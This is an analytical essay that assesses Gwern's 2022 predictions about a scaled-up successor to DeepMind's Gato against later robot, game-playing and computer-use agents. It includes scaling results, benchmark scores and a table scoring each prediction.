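Researchers now have much longer scaling curves for robots than Gato's three points, but most of them measure how performance changes with the amount of data. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success on 25 tasks kept rising as pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and the trend was similar on three kinds of robot. The company Generalist AI used more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation data. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), prediction errors in the company's work fell along a power law as data increased, while small models stopped improving. That fits the idea that a network needs enough capacity to benefit from a large mixture of tasks, but it doesn't show that one task in the mixture helped another.

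Adding more hours of robot recordings also doesn't necessarily add variety. *Physical AI* notes that the recordings are so alike that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data, and even language models gain little after about four passes over the same text. In large imitation-learning experiments summarised in *Teach and Grow* (2026), new objects and environments often helped more than further recordings of familiar ones. Both points favour Gwern's emphasis on varied tasks, but collecting varied data takes more work because someone has to set up each new scene.

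*RoboJEPA* (2026) provides the kind of forecast that Gato's results could not support. It trained world models, which predict what a robot will observe after an action, fitted curves to the results from models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, and checked those curves against models with 4 and 8 billion. A second-order power law predicted the larger models' errors two to three times more accurately than the standard power law. Performance on at least one robot task therefore follows a predictable curve as computing power increases. However, that task is predicting observations, which Gato's training loss excluded, and the curve measures overall improvement, not whether training on one task helps with another.

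### Games the agent had never played

Varied data is cheaper to collect from games, and ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) gives the clearest numbers on how much that variety helps. The agent uses the keyboard and mouse in every game, so its developers didn't have to design a new set of actions for each one. They started with a pretrained vision-language model and trained it further on more than 500 billion tokens.

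In one experiment, the developers measured success in Minecraft as they widened the training data. Without data from other games, the agent succeeded 42% of the time. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised this to 65%, and adding image and video tasks and recordings of agents doing other computer work raised it to 72%. The larger gain came from control tasks, consistent with the assumption behind Gato's design, and the agent had already been pretrained on internet data. But the developers didn't report a run with the same amount of extra training on Minecraft alone, so some of the 23-point gain may have come from longer training.

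The agent also did well in games it had not trained on. In four browser games, its best score in at least five attempts was close to or above the best score of people new to the game, although the developers paused each game while the agent computed its next move. In the shooter Doom, it beat that year's general models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on almost all maps. Those models had far more general knowledge but lacked the same training in play, so practice on other games again seems to have been what mattered.

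Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) shows that neither a pretrained model nor training on gameplay was enough alone. SIMA 1 learned to follow instructions in many games but had to learn language from the annotations on that gameplay. SIMA 2 instead started from Gemini Flash-Lite. The researchers trained it on human play and then by reinforcement learning, keeping Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA out of training. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 could complete only two types of task, while SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. First-time human players also found the tasks hard, succeeding at about 19% of a subset in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA.

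Without the game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded only 3.2% of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, even in the ten environments that SIMA 2 trained on. So the model needed practice before its general knowledge was much use for pressing keys, and practice in games generalised poorly without that knowledge. The comparison between the two SIMA agents doesn't isolate the effect of general knowledge, because SIMA 2 also had reinforcement learning and newer training data.

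Although training on text helped SIMA 2 act in games, training on games made it somewhat worse at text tasks. It scored 15.4% lower than the original Gemini on competition mathematics, 19.5% lower on graduate-level science questions and 8.4% lower on coding, as a proportion of the original scores. The developers had mixed some of Gemini's ordinary training data into the gameplay data to limit these losses, which they regarded as modest.

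### How much a larger pretrained model adds

By 2026 a general model could do some physical work with little or no robot training. Studies cited in *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could generate robot actions and improve them through physical feedback, but it was slow and costly because it reasoned again at each decision.

Yu and colleagues tested whether a robot could use such a model's knowledge without the reasoning. They froze the weights of six pretrained vision-language models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. They then attached a newly initialised network to each model to turn its internal activity into movements, and trained only that network, using the same robot demonstrations every time. Any advantage of one model over another must therefore come from what it had before the robot training began.

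The success rates below are for one set of simulated tasks, LIBERO-Goal, with different numbers of demonstrations per task.

| Demonstrations | 2 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4% | 60.6% | 61.2% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| 25 | 85.2% | 83.0% | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 50 | 85.6% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 95.4% |

The largest model did better with ten demonstrations than the smallest did with fifty. The gap was widest when demonstrations were scarce, which is when transfer should matter most. This is a large change from Gato, which text and image data had helped on only one of four held-out tasks.

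Size may not fully explain the largest model's advantage. The 552-billion-parameter model came from DeepSeek, while the others came from different developers. The DeepSeek model also received more than twice as many tokens for each observation. When the researchers altered the objects and scenes, it scored 45.1%, while the five smaller models scored between 22.8% and 31.3%, with no consistent improvement from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Better pretraining data or more detailed input could explain that gap as easily as size could.

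The large model was also fast enough to use, although the need for speed had kept Gato small. DeepSeek's model activates only a fraction of its parameters for each token and runs once for each series of movements. In a simulated kitchen, computing each series took a median of 216 milliseconds on four H200 graphics processors.

One test compared the gains from general pretraining with those from robot training. A real two-armed robot had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. It succeeded in 4 of 10 trials with the 2-billion-parameter model and in 9 with the 552-billion-parameter model. Yu and colleagues also tried the smaller pretrained model from π0.5, which Physical Intelligence had trained on a large amount of robot data, and it succeeded in 8. When they moved the charger or the socket beyond most of the positions used in training, the three models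 scored 5, 8 and 7 out of 15. Robot experience brought a smaller model almost level with one that had far more pretraining on general data. They did not give the largest model the same robot experience, so the test doesn't show whether the two gains add up.

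## How the forecast compares with the agents that were built

Gwern described the expected successor to Gato in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, which *The Scaling Hypothesis* dates to May 2022. The essay's predictions extend two years, to mid-2024, and a third party evaluated them that October. Gwern has since added comments in square brackets, some dated 2025, which are hindsight and don't count as part of the forecast.

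Gwern expected DeepMind to scale Gato up, perhaps with something more efficient than a plain transformer. In the original text, this successor, Gato2, "should be able to do" robotics, coding, conversation, image generation and game-playing, and to fill out web forms and spreadsheets. With all these skills, it might also prepare its own training by reading a description of a new task's programming interface, then writing the code to connect itself to the task and the reward function to score its attempts.

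Gwern thought agents might improve as suddenly as image generators had, going "overnight" from the most fiddly area of deep learning to general tools that people could fine-tune for their own tasks. But Gwern predicted that most people would not get to do this, because DeepMind would neither release Gato2 nor sell outside programmers access to it through an API. Gwern reasoned that a company with good enough agents would do better to sell the agents' labour.

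Self-driving cars were the exception to this optimism. Gwern expected no major progress on them even if generalist agents suddenly made robots work well. A car's computer couldn't run such large models, driving requires extreme reliability, and the existing companies had invested too much in their hardware and software to start again. But Gwern thought a new company committed to scaling might eventually succeed.

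Gwern also hedged the forecast, writing that Gato2 "may or may not show emergence or remarkable generalization", because a network with so many tasks has a lot to memorise first. Learning facts and habits specific to one task reduces the training loss quickly. A general skill, such as working out a new task from a few examples, improves only an occasional prediction, so the network learns it late. Gwern also warned that there might still be no Gato2 after two years, because of a recession, a war over Taiwan's chip factories or the wrong person in the wrong job. Gwern expected most of what readers were imagining to happen within 10 to 20 years, but most of it not to happen within two.

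The forecast was hedged so broadly that it could hardly fail outright at its deadline. The date each ability arrived and the kind of training that produced it are therefore more useful for judging the forecast than a count of hits and misses.

### What became of the larger Gato

DeepMind did begin work on a larger Gato. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive at the time, said in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview released on 1 July 2022, *Demis Hassabis*, that Gato could be scaled up "massively more" and that DeepMind was in the middle of doing so. He didn't say how large the new model would be or when it would appear.

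Oriol Vinyals, who led deep learning research at DeepMind, was more cautious in the *Oriol Vinyals* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that the researchers had not quite seen internet text and Atari play reinforce each other. Scale might be enough, but he thought it might also take new research. His ideas included telling the network in words that it was about to play an Atari game, and replacing the arbitrary number for a joystick move with the word "up" so that the network could use what it had learned from text.

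Vinyals also contrasted Gato, which DeepMind had trained from scratch, with Flamingo, another DeepMind model from that spring. Flamingo's developers took a trained language model with 70 billion parameters, froze its weights and added about 10 billion parameters for handling images. Most later developers of agents also started from an existing language model, though many then trained all of its weights.

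OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then demanded that DeepMind build its own large language model, which became Gemini, according to *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, The Spectator's review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. By March 2023 DeepMind was reportedly working on Gemini with Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, according to The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind, Pichai is going all in*. Google merged the two laboratories on 20 April. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Pichai said the first big project would be "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", The Next Web reported.

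In a later bracketed note, Gwern wrote that the "ChatGPT Sputnik moment" killed the Gato research, when Pichai ordered the merger and told DeepMind to concentrate on Gemini. Google's statements confirm that priorities changed, but not that the Gato research ended. In the note announcing the merger to his staff, Hassabis called for greater speed and focus but did not mention Gato, ChatGPT or Gemini (Google DeepMind, 2023). The merger also can't have started the shift if the two laboratories were already building Gemini together in March.

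Research based on Gato continued after the merger. Two months later, in June 2023, Bousmalis and colleagues published *RoboCat*, which describes a Gato-based robot agent that learned to control several kinds of arm. But RoboCat covered far fewer kinds of task than Gato and was no larger. Most likely, ChatGPT ended the plan for one enormous Gato, while smaller projects carried on parts of the work. Google later returned to using its largest models for control with Gemini Robotics and SIMA 2, and Gwern mentions the Gemini robots in his note as a possible revival of the approach.

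Shortly before Gemini came out, a participant in the forum thread *What will the scaled up GATO look like?* was highly confident that Gemini would be the scaled-up Gato. Gemini handled several kinds of data in one network, as Gato had. But Gato had trained mostly on control tasks, while Google built Gemini mainly to understand and produce text, images, audio and video.

### Which predictions came true

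At the deadline in mid-2024, most of the abilities on Gwern's list existed in some form, but no single network had them all. OpenAI's GPT-4o held conversations and wrote short programs, but ChatGPT passed requests for pictures to a separate image generator, DALL·E 3. RT-2-X controlled robot arms in laboratories, and SIMA 1 followed simple instructions in video games.

Agents were weakest at office work. *OSWorld* (Xie et al., 2024) tested models on 369 tasks on ordinary computers, using browsers, spreadsheets and other common programs. The best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, compared with 72.36% for people. Models that could explain how to sort a spreadsheet often couldn't find the right place to click. Scores then rose quickly, and Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

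The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, because it uses freelance projects that clients had paid for, including architecture, data analysis, video animation and game development. Evaluators compare the agent's work with a human professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

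Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This jump is close to the sudden change Gwern had described, though it came more than a year after the deadline. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five, so a client would have to check its work. The projects also involve no physical labour, so the result is not evidence about Gwern's hopes for robots.

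The prediction about APIs was wrong. Anthropic began selling computer use through its API in October 2024, and OpenAI and Google also sell access to models that act as agents. In the same essay, Gwern predicted more broadly that the biggest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. In a later note, Gwern called this the most important wrong prediction and argued that nobody could have foreseen ChatGPT's popularity.

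That excuse is reasonable for the broader prediction, but less so for the API. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 through one in 2022, and any company that didn't offer access to its agents risked losing customers to one that did. Companies now sell agents as finished products, much as Gwern expected, but they also sell access to the underlying models.

The prediction about self-driving cars was also wrong. Waymo, Google's sister company, was providing more than 50,000 paid driverless taxi trips a week in May 2024 and more than 250,000 by April 2025. Gwern was right that this growth would not come from putting a Gato-like agent in the car, since Waymo used a system built for driving. But it came after years of the caution that Gwern had expected to hold the industry back.

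The table shows how each prediction turned out. In the last two rows, Gwern predicted that something would not happen, so "no" means that it happened.

| Prediction | True by mid-2024? | True by December 2026? | Systems and their training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | Yes | GPT-4o, later Claude Fable 5.2: internet pretraining, then human feedback and reinforcement learning |
| Coding | For short programs | Yes | The same models, with practice on programs that tests can check |
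| Image generation | Only through a separate model | Yes | DALL·E 3, trained on captioned images; later, image versions of Gemini |
| Web forms and spreadsheets | No | For many tasks | Claude Fable 5.2: general pretraining, then practice at computer tasks |
| Games | In part | In part | SIMA 1: imitation of human players; SIMA 2: Gemini, then human play and reinforcement learning |
| Robotics | In part | In part | RT-2-X and Gemini Robotics 1.5: pretraining on images and text, then robot recordings |
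| All of these in one network | No | In part | GPT-6 Astra comes close, but is slow and costly at controlling robots |
| Agents as off-the-shelf tools | No | Largely | Claude Fable 5.2 and its rivals, which users instruct in words instead of fine-tuning |
| No sale through an API | No | No | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models |
| No major progress in self-driving cars | Doubtful | No | Waymo: a specialised system trained for driving |

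### Learning from attempts instead of from experts

An agent that uses a computer works in much the same loop as Gato did in an Atari game, with screenshots in place of game frames. Unlike Gato, the model usually writes its action as text, such as a command to click at certain coordinates. This is close to what Vinyals had proposed, and it lets the model apply what it learned from text.

The larger difference is in how the agent learns what to do. In its main training, Gato only imitated recorded actions and never learned from attempts of its own. Developers of current agents also use demonstrations, but only as one stage. They start with a model pretrained on a huge amount of text and images, then have it attempt tasks itself and reinforce whatever worked. In the simplest version, training changes the weights in this direction:

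$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\right]$$

Here $p_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the probability the model assigns to its action $a_t$ at step $t$, given everything it has received so far, $h_t$. The score for the whole attempt is $R$, and $b$ is the average score on that task. Suppose a model tries ten times to repair a program, and three of the repairs pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.3. Each action in a successful attempt then gets a weight of 0.7, and each action in a failed attempt gets −0.3. Training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely and those from failed attempts less likely.

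Gato's loss weighted every recorded action equally, regardless of how much it contributed to the result. DeepMind's researchers filtered the training data by score only crudely, discarding the weaker simulated episodes.

A pretrained model trained further with reinforcement learning doesn't need a specialist agent to copy. Gato's reliance on such specialists was the basis of nostalgebraist's complaint that it was a folder of existing agents. Reinforcement learning does require tasks whose results a program or another model can check, and software has many of them. A robot's attempts are slow, someone has to put the objects back afterwards, and success can be hard to measure automatically. This may partly explain why coding agents have advanced faster than household robots.

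Gwern had instead expected Gato2 to learn from rewards by predicting sequences, as a Decision Transformer does. Each sequence would contain a task's description, its code and the reward that Gato2 then earned. Scale mattered in both approaches, but the agents that fulfilled most of the forecast relied on trial and error, which DeepMind had used to train the agents that Gato imitated but not Gato itself.

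### What others expected in 2022

The thread about a scaled-up Gato contains numerical forecasts for "Gato II". Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, almost certainly wrote them, since the post thanks him for suggesting the questions. The forecasts were 75% each that the model would have between 5 and 50 billion parameters and that it would include no significant new algorithms, and 90% that it would be worse than people at Atari games it had not trained on.

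He also gave a 70% chance of transfer, meaning that on most tasks Gato II would outperform a version of itself trained only on that task, with both given the same amount of training on it. DeepMind did not make this comparison in its 2022 experiments.

No one can score these forecasts directly, because DeepMind never published a Gato II. RT-2-X, with 55 billion parameters, would fall just above Kokotajlo's range. His doubt about unfamiliar games seems sound for a model from 2022 or 2023, but by 2025, Game-TARS's results in browser games that were new to it had made that doubt out of date for at least some games. Later experiments found transfer on particular tasks, but none tested "most tasks" by his standard.

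Another participant in *What will the scaled up GATO look like?* made the bolder forecast that, within the following two years, a Gato-like model would have about a trillion parameters, operate a computer reasonably well from text commands, and rank in the top 10% of competitive programmers. The participant thought it might also win a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by ignoring the combinatorics problems.

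Some of the forecast was close. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached the silver-medal standard at the Olympiad, solving all but the two combinatorics problems. OpenAI's o1 reached the 89th percentile in competitive programming that September. But AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 were specialized for mathematics, and o1 was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The participant had predicted the abilities more accurately than the kind of system that would have them. Computer use took about a year longer.

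One commenter in the forum debate gave a 95% chance that nobody would build a Gato 100 times larger, and a 99.9% chance that nobody would build one 1,000 times larger. The commenter thought such a model would be far too difficult to produce, and that developers would have to get training data another way. The commenter predicted the method better than Gwern did. The 552-billion-parameter model that Yu and colleagues connected to a robot is more than 400 times Gato's size, but it was trained almost entirely on general data.

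Rohin Shah, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, doubted that one network for everything would be worth having. He expected it to be "far more economically useful" to train separate networks that used one another as tools. He later called that sentence poorly written and said he had no objection to general networks as such. He just wasn't interested in an agent that did most tasks worse than specialists and could do nothing new in return. A robot that could make a movement shown by an arrow drawn on a picture would count as a new ability for him, but he saw nothing like that in Gato.

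Gwern's idea that a model would write its own reward functions came true in a form closer to what Shah described. In *Eureka*, Ma and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots, then used them to train separate networks that controlled the robots. GPT-4's reward functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks.

The products on sale in 2026 fall between the two views. A single model now handles conversation, code and office software, tasks that developers might have given to different networks in 2022. Yet Google DeepMind still lists separate models for robots, images, music and live audio. Several of these specialist models are built on Gemini, an arrangement that neither Gwern nor Shah described. Shah did expect single networks to take over more tasks as data and computing power grew, while developers continued to use combinations of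 networks for the hardest ones.
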